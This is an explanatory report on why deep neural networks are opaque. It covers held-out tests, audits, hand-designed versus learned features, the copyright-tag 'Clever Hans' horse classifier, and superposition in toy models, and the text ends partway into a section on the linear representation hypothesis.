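# Why deep learning systems are opaque, and how their failures escape tests and audits

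## What features, held-out tests and audits are

Deep learning is a branch of machine learning in which engineers build software by adjusting a very large set of numbers until the software's outputs match a collection of examples. The resulting programs, called deep neural networks, label photographs, flag possible disease in medical scans and, as large language models, write text and computer code. Engineers can usually measure easily how often a network gives the right answer, but even those who built it often find it much harder to tell which properties of the input led to that answer.

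### From input to label

The simplest case is a classifier, a function that takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list. LeNet-5, a network that Yann LeCun and colleagues published in 1998, classified handwritten digits, and several banks went on to use it to read checks. Its input was an image of 32 by 32 pixels, represented as a list of 1,024 brightness values. It used arithmetic to turn those values into one of ten labels, 0 to 9.

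A feature is a property of the input that a model computes and bases its output on. When a model classifies digits, useful features include the number of enclosed holes (an 8 has two, a 0 has one, a 1 has none) and the number of dark pixels in each row. These are designed features, because an engineer chooses their formulas before training. Deep networks rely on learned features, which training produces and nobody specifies.

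A network computes its features in layers, each made up of units. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and (in the most common design) replaces a negative total with zero. With that design, a layer turns a list of numbers x into a new list h = max(0, Wx + b), where W is the table of weights and b is the list of constants. The numbers in h are called activations, and together they form that layer's representation of the input.

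Suppose inked pixels have high values, and one unit has positive weights on a vertical strip of pixels and negative weights on either side. Its activation will be high when the image has a vertical stroke in that place and zero when the paper is blank. A person could name this feature. The next layer computes the same kind of sum on these activations instead of on pixels, so its features are combinations of the first layer's features and are harder to name. The last layer produces ten scores, and the highest score determines the label. Even a first layer of 100 units would need 102,400 weights.

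Training sets those weights. They start out random, so the first outputs are useless. For each training example, a formula called the loss measures how wrong the output was. A common choice is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigned to the correct label. The loss is then about 0.1 if the network gave the right digit a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 if it gave it 0.1. The training program applies the chain rule backwards from the last layer to the first to find the direction in which a small change to each weight would reduce the loss. It moves every weight a small step in that direction (w becomes w − η·∂L/∂w, where L is the loss and η sets the size of the step), then repeats the process with more examples many thousands of times. Language models are trained in much the same way, with the next word of a text as the label.

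The loss depends only on the answers. It has no term for strokes, holes or any other good reason to call something an 8, so training can produce any feature that lowers the loss on the training examples.

### What a held-out test measures

A network with enough weights can largely memorize its training examples, so its score on them means little. Engineers therefore set some examples aside before training and measure performance on those. This is the held-out test, and the accuracy figure in a research paper usually comes from it. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026) notes in a footnote that "accuracy" normally refers to mistakes on data similar to the training data.

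If the held-out examples are random draws from some source, and nobody used them to build or choose the model, then the share the model gets right is an estimate of the probability that it will be right on the next random draw from that source. For a true accuracy p and n examples, the standard error of this estimate is √(p(1 − p)/n). So a digit reader that gets 98.5% of 10,000 held-out digits right will very likely average between 98.2% and 98.8% on further digits from the same source. The estimate requires no knowledge of how the model works, but it covers only the model's average accuracy on that one source.

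A high average score can hide a complete failure on one kind of input. Many people in continental Europe write a seven with a bar through the stem. Suppose that one digit in 200 on American checks is a barred seven, and that the check reader gets every barred seven wrong and 99% of all other digits right. It would still score 98.5% on the held-out test, and someone who saw only that score would have no reason to suspect a problem with barred sevens.

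Now a bank in a country where everyone writes sevens with a bar buys the same software. If a tenth of the digits there are sevens, accuracy falls to 89%, even though the model's weights are the same. The change in inputs is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the data used to build and test a model and the data it receives in use. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) lists distribution shift among the causes of failure that an examiner might look for in training data.

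The barred seven is also a small example of a hidden failure mode, a systematic error that a model's tests do not show. Anyone who thinks of barred sevens can collect some and test the model on them, but failures that nobody has thought of are harder to find.

With language models, it is often unclear what "the same source" would be, because a benchmark is a fixed set of questions and users can ask whatever they like. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence on general-purpose AI, uses the term "evaluation gap" to mean that benchmark scores alone do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in the world.

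### What an audit adds

Cofone and Strandburg open their article with a program Amazon developed to screen job applicants' CVs, which the company found in testing to systematically disadvantage women. A held-out test can be a poor way to discover this kind of bias. If the labels are past hiring decisions that favored men, a program that favors men will score well. To find the bias, someone has to check how the program treats women in particular.

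An audit is a systematic examination of whether a model meets stated claims or standards. *Auditing AI Behavior* (Diakopoulos, 2026) quotes a nearly identical definition from a 2026 MIT Press book, which adds "expectations". A held-out test produces a number from a set of data, whereas an auditor starts with a claim, such as that a hiring tool selects men and women at equal rates, and looks for evidence against it.

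Cen and Alur formalize an audit as a statistical hypothesis test. The auditor starts with a presumption, decides how strong the evidence against it must be to reject it, and then collects data. Suppose the presumption is that the tool selects men and women at equal rates, and that it selects 120 of 400 male applicants and 90 of 400 female applicants. If the underlying rates were equal, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 1.6% of the time. An auditor who tolerates a 5% risk of a false alarm would therefore reject the presumption, while one who tolerates only a 1% risk would not.

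So the choices an auditor makes beforehand matter a great deal, and the law can be vague about them. New York City's Local Law 144, in effect since 2023, forbids employers to use an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The city's rules require selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity, and enough data for statistical significance. Cen and Alur point out that the rules leave key elements of that requirement open.

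The choice of presumption also determines who has the burden of proof. It falls on whoever alleges harm if the law presumes that a tool complies, and on the developer if the law presumes that it doesn't. A presumption that hasn't been rebutted has been tested only against the evidence that somebody collected.

Auditors may be a company's own staff, outsiders the company hires, or third parties such as regulators and journalists. When a product team checks its own product, Diakopoulos would call that an evaluation rather than an audit. Audits can also extend beyond a single model. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that outside auditors verify leading AI companies' safety and security claims using non-public information, including how the companies use their own systems internally.

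What auditors can look for depends on their access. Black-box access lets auditors only send inputs to a model and see its outputs. White-box access lets them inspect and alter the model's weights and activations. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) classes access to documents and training data as "outside-the-box" access, which lets auditors study how the developers built the model and what data they used.

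Cen and Alur compare black-box access to crash-testing a car, and access to the weights to crash-testing it and also inspecting every component. The comparison slightly overstates what access to the weights reveals, because an auditor inspecting a neural network's components does not already know what each one is for, as a mechanic does with a brake.

### Three things called a black box

People also call a model itself a "black box", whatever access an auditor has to it. They may be referring to secrecy, technical illiteracy, or the model's scale and complexity. This division comes from a 2016 article by Jenna Burrell, which *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) summarizes.

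COMPAS, a program US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend, is a black box because its owner treats the method as a trade secret. In *State v. Loomis*, a defendant challenged its use, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges keep using it with written warnings, though the court could not verify the method. The program's documentation suggests that the method is not very complicated. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, argues that any reviewer with statistical training could assess the method if the owner disclosed it, so an order to disclose would largely solve the problem.

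Technical illiteracy is a reader's inability to understand code. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) observes that reading code is a specialist skill. A program that is clear to its programmer may mean nothing to the judge or doctor who depends on it. Training or hiring an expert helps.

When a network is very large, even an expert who can see every weight cannot say on what grounds it labels one scan healthy and another diseased. According to *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026), such networks have too many units, weights and connections to follow, even for people who understand in principle how they work. Training adds a further difficulty, because it may leave nobody able to tell which parts of the finished program follow from human decisions and which come from patterns in the data.

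Anthropic wrote in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) that the strategies its Claude models learn "arrive inscrutable to us, the model's developers". Its researchers had built tools to trace those strategies, but the tools captured only a fraction of the computation. At the time, the researchers needed a few hours to understand the results for a prompt of tens of words.

In this report, opacity means the lack of a description of a model's decision criteria that a person can follow and check. A model can be both secret and opaque, as many commercial language models are, and disclosure removes only the secrecy. In *Deep opacity and AI*, Müller (2025) treats opacity as a relation between a person and a system. A bank's credit program may be opaque to a customer it turns down, even though the bank could find out the reasons. Neural networks are often opaque to experts as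 well.

Cofone and Strandburg argue that technical opacity is overstated. They point out that whoever deploys an opaque model chose to use it, that a more readable model often performs almost as well, and that a company can disclose error rates and training data for any model. These disclosures are useful to a regulator, but they cover the model's results and origins without describing the criteria it uses. The case for a more readable model is also strongest when the inputs are already named quantities, such as income or number of prior arrests, rather than pixels.

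Doboszewski and Elder raise a deeper objection. They argue that people trusted microscopes before they had a full theory of them, and that a method that has proved reliable under known conditions can earn trust without anyone examining how it works inside. This seems right, but that trust then depends entirely on the track record, which covers only conditions like those in which people gathered it. The two philosophers accept something close to this, since they would trust opaque methods in black hole imaging only where other methods provide an independent check.

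Often there is no second method, and then one difficulty leads to the next. Training produces features that nobody specified. Some are shortcuts, cues that predict the right answer in the available data but have no lasting connection with it. The network stores its features on top of one another, an arrangement called superposition, which is one reason its criteria are hard to read from the weights. People who cannot read the criteria cannot predict which inputs will cause a failure, and a held-out test from the same source as the training data may contain none of those inputs. The auditor must then search for a fault without knowing what it looks like.

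## How learned features replaced hand-designed ones

Before 2012, most programs that recognized objects in photographs used features designed by people. Only a minority of computer vision researchers thought that a program could learn good features from the pixels. Within a few years, that had become the standard view. Following one photograph through both kinds of program is the easiest way to see what changed.

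PASCAL VOC 2007 is a public collection of 9,963 photographs on which researchers compared classifiers for 20 kinds of object. One of the photographs shows a horse and rider and has a small copyright tag in the bottom left corner. A classifier has to decide whether the picture contains a horse.

### A pipeline of designed features

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) gives the full settings of an older kind of classifier. The classifier first shrinks the picture to at most 480 pixels a side and discards the color. It then computes SIFT (scale-invariant feature transform) descriptors, which record how brightness changes within small patches.

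For each pixel, SIFT takes the difference in brightness between the neighbors on the right and left, dx, and between the neighbors below and above, dy. The strength of the change is √(dx² + dy²), and dx and dy also give its direction. Where the horse's dark back meets a pale sky, brightness might be 200 just above the edge and 60 just below it, with no change from side to side. In that case dx is 0, dy is −140, and SIFT records a vertical change of strength 140. SIFT divides the patch into a 4 by 4 grid of cells and, in each cell, adds up the strengths separately for eight directions, which gives 4 × 4 × 8 = 128 numbers per patch. HOG (histogram of oriented gradients), another popular hand-designed feature of the period, also adds up brightness changes by direction.

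An auditor can understand everything up to this point, because each of the 128 numbers is the total strength of the brightness changes in one direction in one small square. The auditor can also identify information that the classifier cannot use, such as the horse's brown color, which is already gone.

At the smallest of its four patch sizes, the program takes a patch every four pixels, so a picture of 480 by 360 pixels yields about 10,000 patches. The next steps reduce these to one list of fixed length. First, principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, compresses each patch's 128 numbers to 80. Each of the 80 is a weighted sum of the 128, so it no longer represents one direction in one cell.

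The program then compares each patch with 256 prototypes. These are bell-shaped distributions fitted to patches from the training pictures, without any use of the labels. Prototype k has a center μ_k, a spread σ_k and a share π_k of all patches. For a patch l, the program computes the probability γ_k(l) that the patch belongs to prototype k, and then records how far the patch lies from the center:

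(γ_k(l) / √π_k) · (l − μ_k) / σ_k

It adds a similar term for the squared distance and one number for the membership itself, then averages all of these over the patches to produce a Fisher vector. *Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015) gives the vector's length as (1 + 2D)K, which is 41,216 for D = 80 numbers per patch and K = 256 prototypes.

The averaging, a form of pooling, discards the positions of the patches. To restore some of that information, the program computes a separate Fisher vector for each of eight regions: the whole picture, three strips and four quarters. Together these contain 329,728 numbers. After some rescaling, a linear classifier takes a weighted sum of the numbers, adds a constant, and labels the picture "horse" if the total is above zero. The classifier's weights are the only part of the pipeline that comes from labeled examples.

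The classifier's weights are hard to interpret even when we know exactly what each one applies to. One weight might apply to the average distance from prototype 112, along mixed direction 41, in the lower left quarter of the picture. Nobody can tell from that description what the weight has to do with horses, and there are more than 300,000 others like it. Bach and colleagues note that people generally considered Fisher vector classifiers black boxes, like deep networks. The older classifier was opaque even though every feature had a written formula, because nobody could follow how the features added up to a decision.

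### The same picture in a convolutional network

A convolutional network also starts with small patches, but training sets the numbers it applies to them. For example, in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) built a variant of the network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest. Their network takes in 224 by 224 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value.

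The basic operation slides a small table of weights, a filter, across the picture and computes the same weighted sum at every position. If x(c, p, q) is the value of color channel c at row p and column q, then filter k produces

h_k(i, j) = max(0, b_k + Σ w_k(c, u, v) · x(c, si + u, sj + v))

where the sum runs over all channels c and all positions (u, v) within the filter, b_k is a constant, and s is the number of pixels the filter moves at each step. The grid of outputs from one filter is a feature map. Zeiler and Fergus used 96 filters of 7 by 7 pixels in the first layer, with s = 2. That takes 7 × 7 × 3 × 96 = 14,112 weights, which the network reuses all over the picture. If every unit had its own weight for every input value, a single unit would need 150,528.

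A filter with positive weights in its upper rows and negative weights in its lower rows gives a high output along the horse's back, much as SIFT does. The network then applies pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each 3 by 3 block of a feature map, so a small shift of the horse makes little difference. This leaves 96 maps of 55 by 55 values.

The second layer applies the same formula to these maps, so c now runs over 96 feature maps instead of three colors. One of its filters can give a high output where a horizontal edge meets a vertical one. Each later layer applies the formula to the previous layer's maps and covers a larger part of the picture. The five convolutional layers reduce the picture to 9,216 numbers, and the remaining layers turn these into a probability for each of 1,000 classes.

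A single loss trains all of this. Suppose the network gives "horse" a probability of only 0.1. The derivative of the loss with respect to one weight of one filter is

∂L/∂w_k(c, u, v) = Σ δ_k(i, j) · x(c, si + u, sj + v)

with the sum running over all positions (i, j). Here δ_k(i, j) is the rate at which the loss changes as the sum inside the max at that position increases, and it is zero wherever the max returned zero. The program computes the δ values of each layer from those of the layer above, using the weights that connect the two. (At a pooling step, only the position that held the maximum receives anything.) One mistake about one horse therefore changes the final weights and the edge filters in the same pass. In the Fisher vector pipeline, the same mistake could change only the final weights, since the SIFT formula and the prototypes were already fixed.

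In a review of the field in *Nature*, LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) write that the key aspect of deep learning is that its layers of features are "not designed by human engineers".

### The 2012 ImageNet result

Engineers had designed features by hand because a linear classifier could not reliably recognize objects from raw pixels. LeCun and colleagues give the example of the Samoyed, a white dog that looks like a wolf. Two photographs of Samoyeds in different poses and places may have very different pixels, while a Samoyed and a white wolf in the same pose against similar backgrounds may have nearly the same ones. To sort these photographs correctly, a linear classifier needs features that vary with the small differences between dog and wolf and stay the same when the pose or lighting changes. In the late 1990s, most researchers thought that training could not find such features with little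 prior knowledge, because it would get stuck at weights that no small change would improve.

The ImageNet contest of 2012 changed their minds. Entrants had about 1.2 million labeled training photographs in 1,000 classes, and the main measure was top-5 error, the share of test photographs for which the right label was not among a program's five best guesses. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a convolutional network, later known as AlexNet, and won with an error of 15.3%. The runner-up, which combined Fisher vectors computed from SIFT and other designed features, had 26.2%. (Zeiler and Fergus give 16.4% for the winners, the figure for a version trained without extra photographs.)

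LeCun and colleagues describe the result as almost halving the error, though the reduction was closer to two fifths. They credit it to four things:

- Graphics processors made it practical to train a network with 60 million weights, in five to six days on two cards.
- The function max(0, z) trains faster in networks with many layers than the smooth curves that earlier networks used.
- Dropout sets randomly chosen activations to zero during training, which makes it harder for the network to memorize its examples.
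- Krizhevsky's team made extra training examples by altering the ones it had. It cropped each photograph at random positions and mirrored it, which gave up to 2,048 versions of each.

These four items suggest that learned features won mainly because training them at this scale had become possible. None of the four is a better idea of what a horse looks like, and the basic design wasn't new, since LeNet-5 had already used convolution and pooling. However, the list is partly the winners' own account, as Hinton was on the team, and it doesn't show how much each item contributed.

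### What early and late layers respond to

Researchers could not tell from the contest result what the network had learned. Zeiler and Fergus wrote that without a clear understanding of how such networks work, improving them "is reduced to trial-and-error". To see what had produced a given activation, they set all the other activations in its layer to zero and ran the network's operations backwards, layer by layer, to the pixels. Pooling cannot be reversed exactly because it discards every value but the largest, so their program recorded where each maximum had been and put the value back there. The result looks like a fragment of the original photograph in which the parts that contributed most to the activation stand out.

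They did this for a random selection of feature maps in layers 2 to 5, using the nine strongest activations of each map on photographs outside the training set. Layer 2 responded to corners and to combinations of edges and colors. Layer 3 responded to textures such as mesh, and to printed text. Layer 4 had maps for dogs' faces and birds' legs, and layer 5 had maps for whole objects such as keyboards and dogs in varied poses. The lower layers settled within a few passes through the training data, while the upper ones took 40 to 50.

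Zeiler and Fergus also used the pictures to improve Krizhevsky's design. They saw that its first layer had few filters for patterns of medium fineness and that its second layer contained artifacts caused by the first layer's coarse sampling. They made the first layer's filters smaller and moved them in smaller steps, and the new network classified more accurately.

One map in layer 5 deserves more attention from an auditor than the maps for dogs and keyboards. The nine photographs that activated it most had little in common in the foreground. Running the network backwards showed that the map responded to the grass behind the objects. Nobody had designed it to detect grass, and someone who saw only the photographs would have struggled to guess that it did.

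Zeiler and Fergus also slid a gray square across test photographs and watched the output. When the square covered a Pomeranian's face, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply, and if the dog's ball was still visible, the network classified the photograph as "tennis ball". In a photograph of a car, the strongest feature in layer 5 responded to lettering on the car, but the classification depended most on the wheel. The later layers combine many features, so knowing what the strongest one responds to can fail to show what the decision depends on.

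There are other reasons to be careful with these pictures. *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) reports that the method produced no sharp, recognizable structure when applied to the higher layers of a network without max pooling. The names are also a person's guesses. *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018) calls the subjective reading of such images a major limitation, since it usually rests on visual inspection by the same people who invented the method. "Dog face" is a fair summary of nine pictures, but it does not describe everything that makes the activation rise.

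### Where the human choices went

People who build deep networks no longer design the features by hand, but they still choose and label the data, write the loss function, and set the number of layers and the size of the filters.

Mirror images are a simple example. An engineer designing features by hand could make a horse facing left count the same as a horse facing right by writing a feature that gives the same value for both. Krizhevsky's team instead added mirrored copies to the training data and relied on training to find features that handled them. The engineer's intention is equally clear in both cases. But an auditor can check the formula of the hand-written feature, while for the network the auditor can check only that the mirrored images were in the training data, and then test whether they had the intended effect.

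Bengio, LeCun and Hinton, in *Deep Learning for AI*, describe a similar contrast for AI as a whole. Researchers in the older tradition designed symbols and rules of inference by hand, while those in the newer one design the rules for changing a network's connections, and the network learns its representations from data.

The transformer, introduced in 2017 and now the design behind large language models, requires engineers to specify even less about which patterns the network should find. A convolution has a built-in assumption that neighboring inputs belong together, whereas a transformer layer computes from its activations how much each word should draw on every other word.

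### The horse classifier that relied on a copyright tag

Engineers had chosen every feature the older classifiers used, but that didn't guarantee that the classifiers' criteria were sensible. The horse pictures in PASCAL VOC are a good test of this. Lapuschkin and colleagues compared the Fisher vector classifier described above with a convolutional network similar to Krizhevsky's. They scored both by average precision, which is high when a program ranks the pictures that contain an object above those that don't. The network was well ahead over all 20 classes, with 72.1% against 60.0%. But the two programs were almost level on horses, at 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier. Judging by the horse scores alone, both seemed able to recognize a horse.

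Bach and colleagues had already found in 2015 that this was wrong. They used layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that divides a classifier's score among the pixels of one picture. It starts with the score at the output and hands it back step by step. If unit j has relevance R_j and input i contributed z_ij to it, then input i receives

R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_i z_ij) · R_j

So if a unit with relevance 4 received contributions of 6 and 2 from its two inputs, those inputs get relevance 3 and 1. The pixels' shares add up, at least approximately, to the original score, and coloring each pixel by its share gives a heatmap. For the Fisher vector classifier, the method divides the score first among the entries of the vector, then among the patches that contributed to each entry, and then equally among the pixels of each patch.

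Most of the relevance for the deep network fell on the horse and rider, while almost all of it for the Fisher vector classifier fell on the copyright tag in the bottom left corner. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag because they came from the same online collection of horse photographs. The tags appeared in both the training and test pictures, so using them improved a classifier's score on the held-out test. Apparently nobody had noticed, although PASCAL VOC had been a popular benchmark for years.

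Heatmap methods have faults of their own, so a heatmap alone would be weak evidence, but the researchers could check this one directly. When they edited the tag out of a horse picture, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognized the horse, while the deep network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag into a picture of a sports car on a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier classified it as a horse. Lapuschkin and colleagues name this kind of success after Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions.

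Other classes had similar problems. The Fisher vector classifier recognized boats largely by the water in the lower part of the picture. The hull could count against the answer "boat" because it covered some of the water. When shown a shipwreck on dry land, the classifier labeled it an aeroplane.

Someone still had to look at the right heatmaps to find the tag, and nobody can study thousands of them closely. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed spectral relevance analysis to sort them. It shrinks each heatmap to a 20 by 20 grid and links it to the heatmaps that resemble it most. The program then computes the eigenvalues of L = D − W, where W is the table of links and D is a diagonal table of the number of links each heatmap has. The number of zero eigenvalues is the number of groups with no links between them. Real groups usually have a few links to each other, so in practice one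 looks for several eigenvalues close to zero followed by a jump.

Sorting the Fisher vector classifier's horse heatmaps suggested four groups. In one, the classifier recognized the pictures by horse and rider, and in another by hurdles and other riding equipment. In the other two, it recognized them by the tag, with upright pictures in one group and wide pictures in the other. When the researchers sorted the photographs instead of the heatmaps, they found only one main group, so the pattern was in how the classifier used the pictures and did not stand out in the pictures alone. The sorting is automatic, but a person still has to look at each group and decide whether the classifier's criterion is sensible.

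The comparison does not clearly favor learned features, because the deep network had first trained on ImageNet, which is far larger and more varied than the PASCAL set and includes classes such as "sorrel" (a reddish-brown horse) and "zebra". The Fisher vector classifier had only the PASCAL pictures. Lapuschkin and colleagues credit the earlier training for much of the network's better behavior. They also blame the practice of dividing each picture into eight regions, which gave the linear classifier separate weights for the part where the tag usually was. Engineers had added those regions because they improved test scores.

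The deep network also relied on a bad criterion. It accepted only square pictures, so the researchers had padded the others by repeating the pixels at the border. In photographs of aeroplanes the border is mostly plain blue sky, and the network had learned to treat the blue padding as a sign of an aeroplane. When the researchers padded the pictures differently, its output changed considerably. They had missed the problem when they checked the heatmaps of all 20 classes by eye, and found it only after sorting the heatmaps.

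Having a written formula for every feature therefore did not guarantee that the classifier used a sound criterion. The SIFT formula contains nothing about copyright tags or horses. Training on the labeled examples linked the two through the classifier's final weights, and a deep network can learn the same kind of link from the same kind of data.

The hand-designed formulas gave an auditor a firm limit on what information the program could use, which the network does not. An auditor doesn't need to test whether the Fisher vector classifier recognizes aeroplanes by the color blue, because the classifier discards color first. The convolutional network receives all three color channels, and training can turn any pattern in them into a feature. To rule out a criterion in the network, an auditor has to find out which features training produced, and the weights are the only complete record of them.

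## How a network stores what it has learned, and why it is hard to read

The obvious way to find out which features training produced is to examine a network's units, usually called neurons, and note what makes each one active. This works fairly well for some image classifiers, such as InceptionV1, which has early neurons that respond to curves and little else. It works much less well for large language models. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) write in *Toy Models of Superposition* that neurons with one clear meaning seem to be rare in these models. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several things with no apparent connection.

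### One feature across many neurons

Suppose a layer's activations have to show which of 16 items is in a picture, where each item is one of four shapes in one of four colors. With 16 neurons, the layer can use one for red triangles, one for red squares and so on, and an observer can identify the item from the one active neuron. Eight neurons are also enough, four for the shapes and four for the colors. Even four are enough if the items are numbered from 0 to 15 and each neuron represents one binary digit of the number. Each neuron is then active for eight of the 16 items, which may have nothing in common except that digit.

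Elhage and colleagues, who borrow this example from neuroscience, point out that people call both of the shorter codes "distributed representations," although they work differently. The eight-neuron code keeps shape and color separate, while the four-neuron code saves space by letting unrelated items share neurons.

Activations are graded, so a feature can also be a direction, meaning a fixed proportion between the activations of many neurons. Suppose a layer has two neurons whose activations may be negative, and "red" is the direction (0.8, 0.6) while "round" is (−0.6, 0.8). A red, round object produces the sum of the two directions, which is (0.2, 1.4). Neither activation identifies a feature on its own, but a weighted sum of both gives each feature's strength. For "red" it is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 1.4 = 1, and for "round" it is −0.6 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 1.4 = 1. The next layer already computes weighted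 sums like these, so it can pick out either feature in one step.

Both neurons here are polysemantic, but no information is lost because the two directions are perpendicular. The only difficulty is that an observer has to know the directions. In parts of a network where max(0, z) acts on each neuron separately, this operation somewhat encourages features to line up with single neurons during training. Elsewhere, nothing encourages that alignment. For example, each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running total. Someone could apply the same rotation to every direction in that total, reverse it in the weights that take the total as input, and get the same outputs from entirely different neuron values.

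### Five features in two dimensions

A layer of m neurons has room for only m perpendicular directions. To see what training does with more features than that, Elhage and colleagues built a very small network and made up its data. Each input x is a list of n features. Each feature is zero with probability S, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list to m numbers and then reconstructs it:

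h = Wx

output = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

ReLU(z) means max(0, z). Column i of W is the direction of feature i, and Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped. Entry (i, j) of WᵀW is therefore the dot product of directions i and j, which is zero if they are perpendicular. Otherwise, feature j disturbs the reading of feature i, which is called interference. Training reduces the squared error of the reconstruction, with more weight on features the researchers marked as important.

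With five features and two dimensions, what the network stored depended on how often the features were active. When they were always active, it stored the two most important features in perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was inactive 80% of the time (S = 0.8), it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90% (S = 0.9), it stored all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. Storing more features than a layer has dimensions, as the network did in the last two cases, is called superposition.

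None of this happens without the ReLU. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) also explains that a linear network does best by keeping as many features as it has dimensions and discarding the rest. In the simplest case with a ReLU, two features share one dimension, with directions +1 and −1. If only the first is active, h is 1 and the two readings are 1 and −1. The ReLU turns the −1 into zero, so the interference causes no error. If both are active at full strength, h is zero and both readings are zero, so both features are lost.

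In the pentagon, features A to E are represented by vectors of length 1, placed at steps of 72 degrees. Neighbors have a dot product of cos 72° = 0.309, and features two steps apart have one of cos 144° = −0.809. Setting every entry of b to −0.309 is just enough to cancel the interference between neighbors.

| Feature | WᵀWx, A active | Output | WᵀWx, A and C active | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
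| A | 1.000 | 0.691 | 0.191 | 0 |
| B | 0.309 | 0 | 0.618 | 0.309 |
| C | −0.809 | 0 | 0.191 | 0 |
| D | −0.809 | 0 | −0.500 | 0 |
| E | 0.309 | 0 | −0.500 | 0 |

When A alone is active, the network correctly reads out only A, but at 0.691 instead of 1. (Training corrects the value by making the directions longer. With a length of about 1.2 and b = −0.447, A alone reads 1.) When A and C are both active, they both read zero, and only B, which is absent, has a positive reading.

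No method of reading h can distinguish A and C together from B alone at strength 0.618. The directions of A and C add up to 0.618 times the direction of B, so both cases produce exactly the same two activations. Five of the ten possible pairs fail in this way. The other five pairs are neighbors and are read correctly. For example, when A and B are present together, each is read as 1.

This matters more when features often occur together. Suppose each feature is active in 5% of inputs, independently of the others. About 77% of inputs then have no active feature, and 20% have exactly one. Only about 1.1% have one of the five bad pairs and nothing else. If the network instead gave A and B a dimension each and dropped the other three features, it would miss at least one active feature in 14% of inputs, so overlap works better. If each feature were active half the time, 81% of inputs would have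 two or more active features, and the pentagon would be a poor choice.

Real features are not independent, so overlap raises the training loss even less. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that a text about the Eiffel Tower is unlikely to require features for quantum physics as well. Features that rarely occur together can share space with almost no increase in the loss. By the same reasoning, if A and C never occur together in the training data, there is no training pressure to keep them apart, and a held-out test from the same source will not show the error.

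The pentagon illustrates a mechanism and is not evidence about any deployed model. Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI reproduced the basic experiments, so the toy network does behave this way. But Elhage's team knew the toy network's features because it generated them, whereas nobody has a list of the features in a language model. A larger network also has later layers that might correct such an error. Elhage's team calls it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

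### How much room there is

In a large layer, overlap can be much gentler than in the pentagon, because high-dimensional spaces have room for a great many directions that are almost perpendicular. People sometimes exaggerate how many. *Mechanistic Indicators* repeats an estimate that 100 dimensions can easily hold 100,000 directions at angles between 88 and 92 degrees. That is impossible, by a standard bound that Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, use for another purpose. For ν directions in m dimensions, the largest overlap is at least

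√((ν − m) / (m(ν − 1)))

Among 100,000 directions in 100 dimensions, at least one pair must be 5.7 degrees or more away from perpendicular. Keeping every pair within two degrees would take more than 800 dimensions. Many language models exceed that, so they can still hold many more nearly perpendicular directions than they have dimensions.

The number of features a layer can usefully hold also depends on how many are active at once. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) finds that the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, even if the next layer has to read each feature with a simple weighted sum. Elhage and colleagues derive a much lower ceiling for their toy network, where each feature is active in a fixed share of inputs, so adding features also increases how many are active at once. This ceiling grows only in proportion to m, but it rises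 steeply as features become rarer. By their formula, it is about 33 times higher for features active in one input in a thousand than for those active in one in ten.

In real language models, the vocabulary alone makes some overlap unavoidable. A typical model has to represent more than 50,000 tokens (words and pieces of words) in a few thousand dimensions at most. Liu and colleagues analyzed four families of open language models and found strong superposition in all of them. The models' loss also falls roughly in inverse proportion to their width, as the team's toy network predicts for strong superposition. These results are decent evidence of superposition in real models, but there are other theories of why larger models have lower loss, and we can't infer from the number of tokens how a model stores more abstract features.

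*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on the internals of neural networks, still classes superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. Polysemantic neurons don't prove it, because they can occur without it. The red and round example had them without any overlap, and the review cites work in which they arose even though there were enough neurons for every feature. Extracting readable features from a layer doesn't prove it either, since the tools can find such features even where there is no superposition.

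If superposition is common, it makes a complete search for features much harder. Without overlap, a researcher could find one feature's direction, remove it from the activations, look for the next, and stop when nothing was left. This fails in the pentagon, where removing A's direction leaves a single dimension that B, C, D and E all share. Removing B's then leaves nothing, although the researcher has not found C, D or E. Elhage and colleagues consider a full list of features the most promising basis for claims that a model will not do certain things. Researchers use sparse autoencoders, covered in a later section, to try to recover such a list.

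Overlap may also make a network easier to fool. If other features each slightly disturb the reading of A, an attacker can make small changes to many of them and produce a large false reading of A. In the toy network, vulnerability to such attacks more than tripled as superposition formed. Elhage's team hesitates to say how much of the vulnerability in real networks comes from superposition, because there are other good explanations.

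### Whether features are directions at all

The discussion so far has assumed that a feature is a direction and that a weighted sum measures its strength. Researchers call this assumption the linear representation hypothesis. It comes partly from a well-known result about word embeddings, the lists of numbers that language models use to represent words. Subtracting the list for "man" from the list for "king" and adding the list for "woman" gives a list close to the one for "queen".

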